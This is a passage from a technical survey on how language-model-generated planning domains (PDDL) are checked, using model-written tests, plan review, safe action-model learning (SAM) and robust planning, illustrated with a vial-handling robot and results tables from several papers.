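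PSALM-V checks the problem file in a separate step. After each failure, a language model compares the file with the latest observation. If it finds a mistake in the file, such as a missing object, the system corrects the file and tries again without changing the domain. In the ablation on ALFRED, this check matters about as much as the guessed error messages.

The check can also do harm. Zhu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the weaker Qwen2.5-72B in one component at a time. Replacing it in the problem-file checker did the most damage, lowering the F1 score on ALFRED from 83 to 34 percent. (The unmodified system scored 91 percent in the main results.) With no checker at all, the system scored 65 percent, so a checker that blames the wrong file may be worse than none.

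Physical robots can also carry out an action incorrectly. In a test with colored blocks, PSALM-V's robot arm stacked the blue block on the orange one by mistake. GPT-4o compares the images before and after each action with the action's description and stops the run if they do not match. It then infers a new initial state from the current image, so nobody has to rebuild the scene. PSALM-V recovered the correct domain in all three tasks, after 9.3 actions on average, but the robot achieved only two thirds of the goal conditions.

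The belief update gives some protection against such accidents. If one misleading run contradicts a statement with a belief of 1 in PSALM-V, the belief falls to 0.66 and can recover. (The formula as printed caps every belief at zero, which is presumably a misprint.) But a new false statement usually starts with a belief of 1.

LODGE uses a language model to decide whether a failure comes from the definition of an action or from the skill chosen to carry it out. This leaves out a third possible cause, an incorrect classification of the scene. In the 2025 version, predicates invented by the language model had no classifiers, so the system treated their use as correct. In the later version, the language model writes classifiers for them as Python programs, which are tested against labels from a vision-language model. Kienle and colleagues report an F1 score of 1.00 for the lamp's classifiers,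 compared with 0.84 and 0.71 for two earlier methods. However, the vision-language model's labels can also be wrong, and a classifier fitted to a wrong label would lead LODGE to change an action definition that was right.

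## Tests and criticism written by a language model

Someone who has neither reference plans nor an environment can still ask a language model to look for faults. The model can *review* a domain or a plan by reading the text and commenting on it. It can also write *tests*, such as a problem that should be solvable or an action that should fail. A planner or another program runs the tests, but the model decides what the correct results are.

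The argument for this approach has three premises:

1. The reviewer or tester has relevant knowledge that the draft leaves out.
2. It makes different mistakes from the author.
3. Checking a domain is easier than writing one.

The author and the reviewer are often the same model with different prompts, which makes the first two premises doubtful. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons why a model can still catch its own errors. As a reviewer, it can check one claim at a time, look up evidence for it, and compare drafts that disagree. It can also use a checklist, written by people or drawn from earlier failures, to find a requirement that every draft omitted.

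### Finding faults by reading the domain

In February 2025, Hu and colleagues tested whether a language model can detect semantic errors in generated domains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote domains for their Text2World benchmark. Human annotators and a model, probably Claude again, then judged the domains independently. The model's prompt contained the description, the domain, examples of errors, and a list of things to check, such as whether the preconditions are complete.

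The model's accuracy was 55.0 percent, its precision 56.2 percent and its recall 45.0 percent. Its agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that about half of the domains were faulty, and that the model flagged 45 percent of the faulty domains and 35 percent of the correct ones. In the manual inspection of Claude's domains, 73 percent of those that parsed had semantic errors. If the model flagged faulty and correct domains there at the same rates, a warning would raise the probability of an error only from 73 to 78 percent.

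Newer models do much better on a related task. In August 2026, Bavandpour and Bercher asked models to repair damaged domains without seeing any plans. GPT-4o found 38 percent of the planted errors, and 48 percent of its edits were correct. GLM 5.2, released in June 2026, found 83 percent at high reasoning effort, and 93 percent of its edits were correct. The 2025 result is therefore probably out of date. But every domain in the 2026 experiment was faulty and the models were told this, so the results don't show how often a model would try to repair a correct domain. The planted errors may also be easier for a model to notice than its own mistakes.

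Whether checking a draft is easier than writing it also depends on which model wrote it. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that the ability of the model that generates an answer affects how easy the errors are to detect. In some settings, including when strong models wrote the answers, using a larger verifier brought no benefit. A stronger model's mistakes may thus be fewer but harder to find.

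### Reviewing plans instead of domains

A missing precondition is hard to notice in a domain because no written line is wrong, but its consequences are easier to see in a plan. Under fault C, where `pick` does not require a free gripper, the seven-step plan has the robot pick up one vial and then another without putting the first one down. A reader who knows that the robot has one gripper can see the problem without knowing any PDDL.

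*PDDLCoder* uses this idea. Its reviewer receives the description, the names and parameters of the actions, and the plan, but not the generated domain. According to the paper, a reviewer who saw the domain might focus on how the PDDL is written instead of whether the plan makes sense. The system then runs the final plan in an environment that the repair loop never had access to. The table shows how many problems DeepSeek V4 Flash solved, calculated from the published percentages.

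| Domain | Problems | Solved with plan review | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring and Peg | 30 | 28 | 12 |
| Satellite | 36 | 34 | 26 |
| Elevator | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Hanoi | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| **All** | **106** | **95** | **73** |

Most of the gain came from Ring and Peg, where models' plans often move a ring from under another. The model could evidently recognize this mistake, even though it had left the condition that prevents it out of its domain. This supports the premise that a reviewer can supply missing knowledge, at least when it is common sense. The small loss on Hanoi could be due to chance, since each problem had only one run.

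The quality of the review depends on the model that writes it. With Gemma 4 31B as the reviewer, 31 of the 106 final plans failed in the environment, compared with 9 when DeepSeek was the reviewer, and the paper reports that Gemma often failed to point out problems. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) also found large differences between models that review plans. DeepSeek-R1 found 62 to 68 percent of the errors and raised almost no false alarms, while o4-mini found 85 to 90 percent with a precision of 80 to 91 percent. Both models' recall was well above the 45 percent for reading domains, although the tasks and models differ.

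Reviewing plans misses the same faults as executing them. The reviewer has nothing to criticize under fault E, where `drop` requires a cap, and no two-vial plan to read under fault B, where `drop` never frees the hand.

### UniDomain: problems written from the predicates

Ye, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *UniDomain*, combine model-written tests with plan review. Their system turns 12,393 videos of robot demonstrations into small planning domains, one per video. A vision-language model drafts each domain from selected frames, and a language model revises it. Two checks follow:

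1. A language model writes five test problems of increasing difficulty. It sees the task instruction and the domain's predicates but not its actions, so it cannot adapt the problems to faulty actions. If a planner solves fewer than 60 percent of them, the model receives the planner's full output and revises the domain.
2. Another language model reads the plan for the hardest problem that the planner solved and looks for steps that violate physical constraints or common sense, such as stacking an object on itself. Any objection leads to another revision.

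The system repeats the checks for up to five rounds and discards the domain if it still fails.

With a threshold of 60 percent, a domain can fail two of the five problems and still pass. Some tolerance is sensible because a model can easily write a problem that has no solution. But suppose three of the test problems for the vial robot involve one vial and the other two involve two vials. A domain with fault B solves the three one-vial problems and passes. The reviewer then receives a plan for one vial, which is correct, so the domain passes that check too.

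Hiding the actions makes the tests more independent of the draft, but the tests can still describe only what the domain's predicates can express. For example, if the domain has no predicate for a spoiled vial, no test problem can contain one.

Ye and colleagues also removed parts of the process in an experiment with 40 demonstrations. Without the solvability check, domains often had disconnected actions and incomplete predicates. Without the plan review, domains were solvable but missed essential parts of the task's logic. A single attempt with no checking or revision succeeded 28 percent of the time. However, a domain counted as successful if it passed the same two checks, so versions that received feedback from either check had an advantage. The experiment shows that the model can learn to satisfy the checks, but not that its domains are correct.

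Results on 100 separate tasks are better evidence, because human experts made the final judgment there. Ye and colleagues merged 40 of the small domains into a larger one that passed every syntax, solvability and plan check. Planning with this larger domain succeeded on 85 percent of the tasks. Some of the failures may come from problem files the system wrote for individual tasks, but passing every check did not guarantee success.

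### Agent2World: a researcher and two testers

*Agent2World*, from December 2025, gives the tester a larger role. It uses a single language model as four agents. The first searches the web for details missing from the description and writes a fuller specification. The second writes the domain. The third, the *unit tester*, writes small programs that check individual predicates, actions and rules. The fourth, the *simulation tester*, tries to carry out tasks in the resulting model and reports problems such as unreachable goals or missing preconditions. The testers write new tests in response to each draft instead of applying a fixed set.

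The next table shows the results on Text2World with GPT-4.1-mini. The last column is calculated on the earlier assumption that invalid files score zero.

| Method | Valid files, % | Average component score, % | Precondition score, % | Precondition score of valid files, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 45.5 | 38.5 | 33.9 | 75 |
| Up to three corrections after parser errors | 78.2 | 60.1 | 49.3 | 63 |
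| One agent with search and testing tools | 79.2 | 69.6 | 60.1 | 76 |
| Full team | 93.1 | 75.4 | 63.7 | 68 |

The full team had the best overall scores, with an average component score 15.3 points above the parser loop's. But its main advantage over the single agent was that it produced more valid files. Its share of valid files was 13.9 points higher, while its precondition score was only 3.6 points higher, so the additional valid files probably had many wrong or missing preconditions.

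The two rounds of testing made little difference on this benchmark. The final domain scored higher than the first draft in 14 percent of cases and lower in 7 percent. Some of the improvements probably came from fixing syntax, since syntax errors fell from about 20 to 11 per 100 domains over the same rounds. A domain can get worse when a test has the wrong expected result and leads the author to change something that was right.

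The paper reports results without individual team members only for another benchmark, in which the model writes 18 simulated environments in Python. *Accuracy* measures how well the program predicts the next state, the reward and the end of an episode. *Return* measures how well a planner performs when it uses the program, on a scale where random actions score 0 and a planner with the true environment scores 1.

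| Version | Accuracy | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| No web researcher | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| No simulation tester | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| No unit tester | 0.41 | 0.24 |

Removing the unit tester reduced the return the most, cutting it in half. This result is not a good guide to PDDL, because half of the Python programs initially had the wrong function signatures or data formats. A test can find such errors without knowing how the environment should behave, and in PDDL a parser already finds most of their equivalents. The closest PDDL comparison is between the single agent and the full team, but these differ in more than the testers.

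*Agent2World* also uses the testers to select training data. GPT-4.1-mini produced the examples, and the pipeline kept 1,526 runs whose final result passed the tests and further quality checks, including 483 of 600 PDDL runs. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on these runs gave an average relative gain of 30.95 percent over the original model. On Text2World, its share of valid files rose from 27.7 to 44.6 percent and its average component score from 21.8 to 28.2 percent. Its precondition score rose only from 16.4 to 17.4 percent, so for PDDL the model mostly learned to write files that parse. Some of the gain may come from imitating GPT-4.1-mini, a stronger model, rather than from the testers' selection.

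### When the author and the tester make the same mistake

A test exposes a fault only if the tester expects the right result. For the vial domain, the necessary knowledge differs from fault to fault:

| Fault | A test that exposes it | What the tester has to know |
|---|---|---|
| B: `drop` never frees the hand | Pick up a capped vial, put it down and pick it up again. This should work. | How grippers work |
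| C: `pick` does not require a free hand | Pick up a second capped vial while holding the first. This should fail. | That the robot has one gripper |
| D: `pick` does not require a cap | Pick up an uncapped vial. This should fail. | The laboratory's rule |
| E: `drop` requires a cap | Put down an uncapped vial that is already in the gripper. This should work. | That the rule covers only picking up |

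Suppose the description does not mention the rule about caps. The author writes `pick` without the cap requirement, which is fault D. The tester reads the same description and writes a test that passes only if the robot can pick up an uncapped vial. The domain passes, so it appears correct. If the author had included the requirement, the same test would have failed, and the feedback would have led the author to remove the requirement, introducing fault D into a correct domain.

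If the description does contain the rule and the author merely overlooked it, a tester that reads the description again has a good chance of noticing. Whether testing helps therefore depends on how often the tester repeats the author's mistake. Let $A$ be the event that the author omits a necessary condition and $T$ the event that the tester omits it too. The probability that the fault survives is

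$$P(A \text{ and } T) = P(A)\,P(T \mid A).$$

If the author and the tester each omit the condition 20 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the fault survives in 4 percent of cases. If the tester repeats 60 percent of the author's omissions, it survives in 12 percent. If neither can learn the rule, $P(T \mid A)$ is 1 and the tester catches none of the author's omissions.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that mistakes are far from independent, even between different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models overlapped more, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian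 Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. These rates are not values of $P(T \mid A)$, because they count only questions that both models got wrong, and neither study involved planning domains.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Surprising outcomes may explain part of that correlation, since they make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

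### Different models and outside documents

A different model should share fewer mistakes with the model that wrote the domain than a copy of that model would. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favored solutions that resembled their own reasoning, and that verification by a model from another family was often more useful than self-verification. The reduction in shared mistakes may be small, though. Kim and colleagues estimated that, for models of similar accuracy, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on another.

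Taking a vote among several models is not a reliable remedy either. In the study of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 percent of the time, but voting did not reliably select it. This suggests investigating disagreements between generated domains instead of settling them by vote. If one of ten drafts requires a cap before `pick`, a vote would discard the requirement, but someone could check whether the laboratory has such a rule.

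Looking things up is a direct way to fill in missing information, and the web researcher in *Agent2World* is the clearest test of it. Removing the researcher lowered the return on the Python environments from 0.48 to 0.29. Adding a researcher to an earlier method, GIF-MCTS, raised its return only from 0.35 to 0.36. The experimenters blocked websites that contained the benchmark's solutions, but some of the environments are standard ones with public documentation, such as CliffWalking, a small grid world from the Gymnasium collection.

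A private laboratory's rules are less likely to be online. A web search might return general advice to cap vials before moving them. This happens to match the rule in this laboratory, but it would make the domain over-restrictive for a laboratory that allows open vials. The laboratory's own safety manual would be a better source. With the manual, even a copy of the model that wrote the domain could write the test that exposes fault D, while a different model that reads only the original description would have to guess the rule.

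## What a finite set of tests leaves undetermined

Reference plans, exploration walks and tests written by a model all add to a finite set of results. Many domains, including faulty ones, can fit the same results. Once a repair loop reaches any of these domains, the tests produce no more feedback.

### The domains that fit a record

Suppose the record lists, for each action, the state before it and either the state after it or the fact that it failed. A domain is *consistent* with the record if it meets two conditions:

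- Whenever an action succeeded, all its preconditions held in the state before, and its effects produce the state after.
- Whenever an action failed, at least one of its preconditions did not hold.

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala) describes the whole set of consistent domains without listing its members. A *literal* is a fact or its negation. If the record contains no failures, an action's preconditions can be any selection of the literals that held every time before it ran. Its effects must include every observed change and may also include any literal that held every time after it ran.

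Suppose the vial robot carries out the nine-step plan and reliable sensors record every state. Seventeen literals could still be preconditions, although the intended domain has only ten. Another eight literals could be effects that changed nothing in this run. Each of these 25 literals can be present or absent independently, so 2²⁵ domains, about 34 million, fit the record.

The 34 million domains that fit the record include the printed one and the versions with faults C, D and E. The record excludes only fault B, because the record shows the hand becoming free after `drop`. The printed domain and the one with fault C, where `pick` does not require a free hand, predict the same state after each of the nine steps. Their predictions differ for the sequence cap, cap, pick, pick, which the robot never tried. If the robot tries it and the second pick fails, only domains in which `pick` requires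 `(hand-free)` will still fit, which removes exactly half of the 34 million.

Some differences between domains that fit the test results are ones no test can reveal. For example, one domain might add `(not (holding ?v))` to the preconditions of `pick`, but a vial cannot be in a room and in the gripper at once, so the extra condition always holds when the others do. Further tests could reveal other differences. The results also fit a domain in which the robot may not cap the same vial twice, and a single attempt to do so would show whether that restriction is correct.

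Whether a difference is reachable depends on the problems the domain will be used to solve. For example, fault E, where `drop` requires a cap, matters only if a problem can start with an uncapped vial in the gripper.

Aineto and Scala's algorithm detects that it has found the true domain when only one candidate remains. This never happens for the vial robot, because no experiment can determine whether `pick` requires that the robot is not already holding the vial. The algorithm also detects when no candidate remains, which means that the record contains an error or that the true domain was not among the initial candidates.

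### How many trials without a failure are enough

A difference may be reachable but rarely encountered. If a random walk reaches a situation that reveals the difference with probability $p$, then $n$ independent walks all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.001$, 1,000 walks all miss it about 37 percent of the time, and reaching it at least once with 95 percent probability takes 2,995 walks.

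The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when every trial succeeds. A domain that fails in 1 percent of trials has a probability of 0.049 of passing 300 independent trials in a row. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore bound the failure rate at about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. For $n$ trials without a failure, the bound is roughly $3/n$.

This bound applies only if the loop stopped changing the domain before the trials began. Suppose a loop writes 200 drafts, each of which fails in 2 percent of cases, and gives each draft its own 300 trials. Each draft has a 0.2 percent chance of passing all its trials, but the chance that at least one draft does is 37 percent. If one does, a loop that keeps the best-scoring draft will choose it, even though it fails as often as the others. Fresh trials of the chosen draft would restore the bound.

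### Why plans run into faults that random tests miss

Even with fresh trials, the bound holds only if situations occur as often in use as they did in the trials. Plans and random walks reach situations at different rates. As with fault C, a planner that minimizes plan cost takes the shortcut created by a missing precondition even if random walks rarely find it, so a fault that appears in one walk in a million can still invalidate every plan.

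Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang (2020), in *Domain Concretization from Examples*, use the shortcuts a planner finds to test whether a robot's domain is incomplete. They assume that a human demonstrator always follows an optimal plan, and check whether the robot's domain allows a better one. In one example, a robot packs three items into boxes, and its domain doesn't include fragility. The demonstrator takes eight steps because she opens a second box to avoid stacking the third item on a fragile one. The robot's best plan takes seven steps and stacks all three items in one box. The demonstrator would have used that plan if it were allowed, so the domain must be missing something.

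The same comparison would expose faults C and D if a technician's log contained the nine-step plan, because both faulty domains allow seven-step plans. But a demonstrator who takes one unnecessary step makes a correct domain look faulty, and the comparison misses any fault that offers no shortcut in the demonstrated tasks.

In *LAPI(S)2*, Musumeci, Drid and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write files for seven competition domains with 20 problems each, using feedback from validators and simulators. All the final plans passed validation under the generated files, but only 73 percent ran in a simulator of the reference domain. The rate was 90 percent for Blocksworld, Barman and Grippers, 45 percent for Tyreworld and 35 percent for Storage.

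Some of these failures may have causes other than faulty domains. The problem files may be wrong, or the language model may have mistranslated names from the generated files into the simulator's names. The paper reports that every other method it tested scored zero in the simulator, including LLM+P, which plans with the reference domain. Faulty domains cannot explain LLM+P's zero, so mismatched names or a similar problem probably affected the comparison.

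### Safe action models

A system can avoid unsafe shortcuts by using only what all consistent domains allow. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, proposed this for concrete actions, such as moving from room A to room B. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, extended it to action schemas, so that an observation of one vial also counts for the others. Their algorithm, SAM, works as follows:

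1. Give each action every possible literal as a precondition, and no effects.
2. Each time the record shows the action succeeding, remove the preconditions that were false in the state before.
3. Add as an effect every literal that was false before the action and true after it.

One record shows the four-action plan for a single vial: cap, pick, move, drop. `move` starts with six preconditions: the robot is and is not in the starting room, it is and is not in the destination, and its hand is and is not free. No state satisfies all six, so the action can't be applied at first. In the record, the robot moves from A to B while holding the vial. Step 2 removes the three preconditions that were false before the move. The remaining three require that the robot is in the starting room, that it is not in the destination, and that its hand is not free. Step 3 adds two effects: the robot is in the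 destination and is no longer in the starting room.

The next table shows what the algorithm learns from this record and from the nine-step plan for two vials.

| Action | Intended preconditions | Extra ones after the four-step plan | Extra ones after the nine-step plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cap` | Robot and vial in the room, hand free | Vial not held, vial uncapped | The same |
| `pick` | Robot and vial in the room, hand free, vial capped | Vial not held | The same |
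| `move` | Robot in the starting room | Robot not in the destination, hand occupied | Robot not in the destination |
| `drop` | Robot in the room, vial held | Vial not in the room, hand occupied, vial capped | The same |

In the learned domain, `pick` still requires a free hand and a capped vial, so the domain has neither fault C nor fault D, even though the record contains no failed action. It does have fault E, because the robot never dropped an uncapped vial.

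### Why every plan from a safe model works

Juba and colleagues call a learned model *safe* if, whenever it allows an action in a state, the true model also allows the action there and produces the same next state. They prove that SAM always returns a safe model. Every plan for the learned model therefore also works in reality, under the assumptions below. The argument has three steps:

1. SAM removes a precondition only after the action has succeeded without it. It never removes a true one, so the learned preconditions are at least as strict as the true ones.
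2. SAM adds an effect only after observing the change, so all the learned effects are real.
3. SAM may miss a real effect that never changed anything in the record. But then that literal was already true before every recorded use, so it is still among the learned preconditions. Whenever the learned model allows the action, the literal already holds, and it still holds afterwards.

The proof assumes that actions have deterministic effects, that the learner fully observes every state, and that it knows which action occurred with which objects. Preconditions and effects must be plain lists of literals, and each parameter of an action must stand for a different object. Otherwise, if one object fills both parameters of an action and a fact about it changes, the learner cannot tell from the record which parameter the effect belongs to. Juba and colleagues describe an extended version for such cases,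 which allows the action only where the ambiguity makes no difference.

Errors in the observations are more dangerous. SAM never restores a precondition once it has removed it, so if a camera even once misclassifies a capped vial as uncapped during a pick, the domain loses the cap requirement and acquires fault D. Jewett and colleagues mention an earlier method that also learned overly permissive preconditions from noisy observations. Juba and colleagues expect that a version of their method could tolerate random noise at a known rate, but it would be safe only with high probability.

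### What the caution costs

A safe model can rule out plans that would work. In the model learned from the four-step record, `move` requires an occupied hand, so the two-vial problem has no solution. The robot can deliver one vial to room B, but it can return to room A only by carrying a vial back. In the nine-step record, the robot walks back with a free hand at step 6, so the model learned from that record doesn't include the requirement. Stern and Juba point out that with no record, the learned domain has no usable actions.

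SAM finds the most cautious consistent model. Aineto and Scala prove that this model allows exactly the transitions that all consistent models share. It therefore allows as much as it safely can, because any other transition might be wrong.

They also construct an optimistic counterpart, which allows every transition that at least one consistent model allows. Its plans may fail, but if it has no plan for a problem, then no plan exists. A repair loop can use the two models together to interpret a planner's failure. If the cautious model has a plan, the robot can execute it. If only the optimistic model has one, there is too little data to decide whether the task is possible, as with two vials after the four-step plan. The optimistic model is harder to plan with because its actions can have several possible outcomes.

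SAM needed very little data when Juba and colleagues tested it on 12 competition domains, using records of plans that a planner had found in the true domain. It learned a model equivalent to the true one from a single plan in 11 domains and from two plans in the twelfth, Parking. The number of recorded actions ranged from 1 for a sliding-tile puzzle to 72 for the largest Parking problem. FAMA, which looks for any consistent model and does not guarantee safety, always needed at least as many actions as SAM. On the largest Floortile problem, FAMA needed 52 and SAM needed 16.

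"Equivalent" here allows redundant preconditions. In the paper's delivery example, SAM keeps the requirement that a package is not already on the truck before loading. The competition domains may also be unusually easy to learn. When Aineto and Scala collected plans in four of them, they found no new kinds of observations after the second problem, so they added parameters to the actions to make learning harder.

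The theoretical guarantee requires much more data. Let $K$ be the number of facts that could appear in each action's preconditions or effects, summed over all actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, SAM's model fails to solve at most a share $\varepsilon$ of solvable problems if the record contains at least

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(2K \ln 3 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

plans. The number comes from a count of possible models, since each fact can appear positively, negatively or not at all in both preconditions and effects. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5 percent, the delivery example has $K = 6$ and needs 324 plans. The vial domain has $K = 18$ and needs 851, although a single nine-step plan teaches SAM nearly everything. The formula is so demanding because it has to cover every possible domain of that size and every distribution of problems.

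The 5 percent applies only if future problems come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Safety holds even if the distribution changes. If the laboratory starts using the robot for unfamiliar tasks, the planner may fail more often to find a plan, but the plans it finds will still work. The bound from 300 successful trials may not hold for such tasks, because they can raise the failure rate of the plans themselves.

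### Combining caution with a language model's guesses

A language model makes nearly the opposite mistakes. From the name `move` alone, it would probably infer that a robot can cross a room with an empty gripper, which SAM cannot infer from the four-step record. But if the description omits the laboratory's rule, the model has no basis for requiring a cap, while SAM keeps the requirement because the robot never picked up an uncapped vial.

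PSALM, the system that learns from named preconditions, already combines a language model's proposals with observed effects, but it doesn't guarantee safety. A more cautious combination would use SAM's domain for planning and the language model's draft to choose experiments. Any precondition that SAM keeps and the draft omits is worth testing. After the four-step record, these preconditions would include the occupied hand for `move`, which one empty-handed trip would eliminate. If the draft has fault D, they would also include the cap for `pick`. Someone would have to approve the `pick` experiment, because the gripper would carry it out and break the rule.

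### Planning with several candidate domains

Instead of choosing one domain, a planner can look for a plan that works in many. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let the person who writes a domain mark preconditions and effects as possible and give each a probability. With $K$ such marks there are $2^K$ candidate domains. The *robustness* of a plan $\pi$ is the total probability of the candidates in which it reaches the goal:

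$$R(\pi) = \sum_{i \,:\, \pi \text{ works in } D_i} P(D_i).$$

In a repair loop, the probabilities could come from a set of drafts. Suppose nine of ten drafts say that `pick` requires a free hand and six of ten say that it requires a cap. If the two questions are independent, the plans for two vials compare as follows:

| Plan | Steps | Works if | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up both uncapped vials, cross once | 5 | `pick` requires neither | 0.04 |
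| Cap both, pick up both, cross once | 7 | `pick` does not require a free hand | 0.10 |
| Carry the uncapped vials one at a time | 7 | `pick` does not require a cap | 0.40 |
| The nine-step plan | 9 | Always | 1.00 |

A planner that minimizes length would choose the five-step plan, which is the least likely to work. The nine-step plan works whichever drafts are right, so nobody has to settle the disagreement before the robot starts.

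Making a plan more robust usually makes it longer. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, robots have to load heavy containers, and each manufacturer's robots have a 70 percent chance of being too weak. Trying robots from $k$ manufacturers succeeds with probability $1 - 0.7^k$. With five manufacturers available, raising the required robustness from 0.3 to 0.4 lengthened the plan from 48 to 66 actions and the search from about four minutes to nine. Much of this increase was unnecessary, because the planner ignored costs and used all five manufacturers when two would have given a robustness of 0.51.

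Nguyen and colleagues also assume that an action whose preconditions do not hold does nothing, so the plan can continue with another robot. In a small example with eight equally likely candidates, this assumption gives a plan a robustness of 3/4, but the figure would be 1/2 if a failed action ended the plan. The lower figure applies to a robot that might drop a vial when a pick fails.

Sharma and colleagues generate the candidate domains automatically. They search for the smallest additions to an incomplete domain that make the human demonstrations valid and minimize their plan cost, then look for a plan that works in as many of the resulting domains as possible. They need to prefer small additions because infinitely many domains fit any set of demonstrations when the search can invent new predicates. They report that robust planning raised the success rate in the complete domain with little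 effect on plan cost.

Language models make it easy to generate many candidate domains. *Planning in the Dark* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2025) has several instances of a model each write every action, then combines one version of each action in every possible way. With ten instances, the four actions of the vial domain give 10,000 candidates. A program compares each action with its description using a sentence encoder, which turns texts into vectors that lie close together when their meanings are similar, and discards poor matches. A planner then solves the task in each remaining domain, and the program ranks the plans by the similarity scores of the actions.

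Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn generate so many candidates mainly to find a solvable one. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance of getting a solvable domain rises from less than 0.0001 percent with one instance to more than 95 percent with several. Because a solvable domain can still be wrong, they also filter by meaning. To help the encoder detect small errors, they train it on correct actions that they have altered by removing, adding, negating or moving a predicate.

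Their ranking scores each plan by the domain it came from and does not check whether it works in the others. Replaying every plan in every surviving candidate would estimate each plan's robustness with little extra computation. However, discarding unsolvable candidates favors permissive ones, and those that remain may share a mistake. If they all lack the cap requirement, the plan that carries uncapped vials one at a time would have an estimated robustness of 1.

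## Missing predicates and rules the environment does not enforce

Extra candidate domains do not help when they all share a mistake, and extra tests do not help with some faults. A fault is *invisible in principle* to a source of feedback if every test from that source gives the same result for the faulty domain as for the intended one. It is invisible only *in practice* if some test would distinguish the two domains but people seldom run it. Fault D, where `pick` does not require a cap, and fault F, where no predicate records whether a vial is warm, are both invisible in principle to a robot whose gripper closes on any vial. For fault D, running the robot more often can make the domain worse.

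### Rules that people made

An environment *enforces* a rule if it rejects every action that breaks the rule. The real gripper does not enforce the laboratory's rule about caps, and the exploration-walk score therefore penalizes a domain that contains it. This follows from the score's definition as the harmonic mean of two shares:

1. Every walk from the correct domain also runs on the robot, so $m_{G \to E} = 1$.
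2. In the other direction, a walk runs in the correct domain only if it never picks up an uncapped vial. Random sampling gives every executable sequence some chance of occurring, so this share, $m$, is below 1.
3. The correct domain's score is therefore $2m/(1+m)$, which is also below 1.

The domain with fault D allows exactly what the gripper allows, so both of its shares are 1 and so is its score.

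For the two-vial problem, with walks of up to ten steps, the correct domain scores only 0.60. A draft with faults C and D scores 0.85, because its walks fail only on a second pick with a full hand. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring draft would keep this one over the correct domain.

The feedback message also encourages the language model to delete the cap requirement. It reports that the robot picked up a vial and that the draft does not allow this, and deleting the requirement is the smallest edit that removes the conflict. Feedback of this kind overrode a mistaken description in Termes, but here it would override a correct rule. A model that finds the rule in the description may keep it anyway, but drafts without it would still score higher.

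The penalty follows mathematically but was not measured. Mahdavi and colleagues tested only with simulators that ran reference domains and enforced every rule in them.

A planning researcher could reply that the rule never belonged in the preconditions. On this view, a domain should describe what the robot can do, and prohibitions should stand somewhere else. Several formalisms work this way:

- *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz and colleagues, 2022) adds a formula that must stay false throughout the plan.
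- *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) uses the constraints field of PDDL3, a later version of the language, for rules such as never placing a block on a fragile one.
- *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) attaches a danger condition to some actions. If the condition holds when the robot acts, a counter rises, and the goal requires the counter to end at or below a threshold. In the paper's benchmark the threshold is zero, so a single dangerous action makes the plan unsafe, although the robot can still execute it.

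The choice between avoid and danger conditions matters even for the vial robot. An avoid condition against holding an uncapped vial is too strict. If a technician has placed one in the gripper, the condition is already violated, but the intended domain lets the robot put that vial down. A danger condition on `pick` matches the rule exactly.

Separating the rule from the domain removes the penalty, since the domain without the cap requirement then correctly describes the gripper. But the score is now 1 whether or not anyone has written the rule in its new place, so the tests cannot detect that it is missing. Someone could also change the environment. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) proposes modest modifications to an agent's surroundings that reduce the harm it does. A sensor that stops the gripper from closing on an uncapped vial would let ordinary tests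 check the rule, but whoever installs the sensor must already know the rule.

### Safety conditions that models leave out

No experiment described so far measures how often a generated domain lacks a rule that its environment does not enforce. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence. It tested 13 language models on household tasks with hidden hazards, such as toasting a sandwich still in a flammable wrapper. In one test, the model received the instruction, the initial state, the goal and an action's name, and wrote the action's preconditions and effects. The score is the proportion of conditions that match the reference. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored highest, at 68.0 percent, followed by o1-mini at 62.6 and GPT-4o at 62.1. The larger reasoning model o1 scored 46.6.

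These scores mix safety conditions with ordinary ones, so they do not show which kind the models omitted. In a second, more specific test, the models wrote plans for about 400 such tasks, and a program executed each plan under rules that include the safety conditions. The best model, o1, produced a safe and complete plan for 44.75 percent of the tasks. In another 34 percent it left out a necessary step, which was by far its most common error. Necessary steps in these tasks often serve to prevent harm. This test covers plans rather than domains. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better.

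GPT-4o wrote about 4,000 scenarios for the benchmark, and about 1,400 remained after automated checks and corrections, including a check that a planner could solve them. Two expert annotators then reviewed these and kept about 900. They rejected scenarios that violated common sense or contained no real hazard, and any they disagreed on, so not all of the roughly 500 rejected scenarios were faulty. Son and colleagues conclude that automated verification alone cannot guarantee that a specification keeps its intended meaning.

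### What people avoid doing

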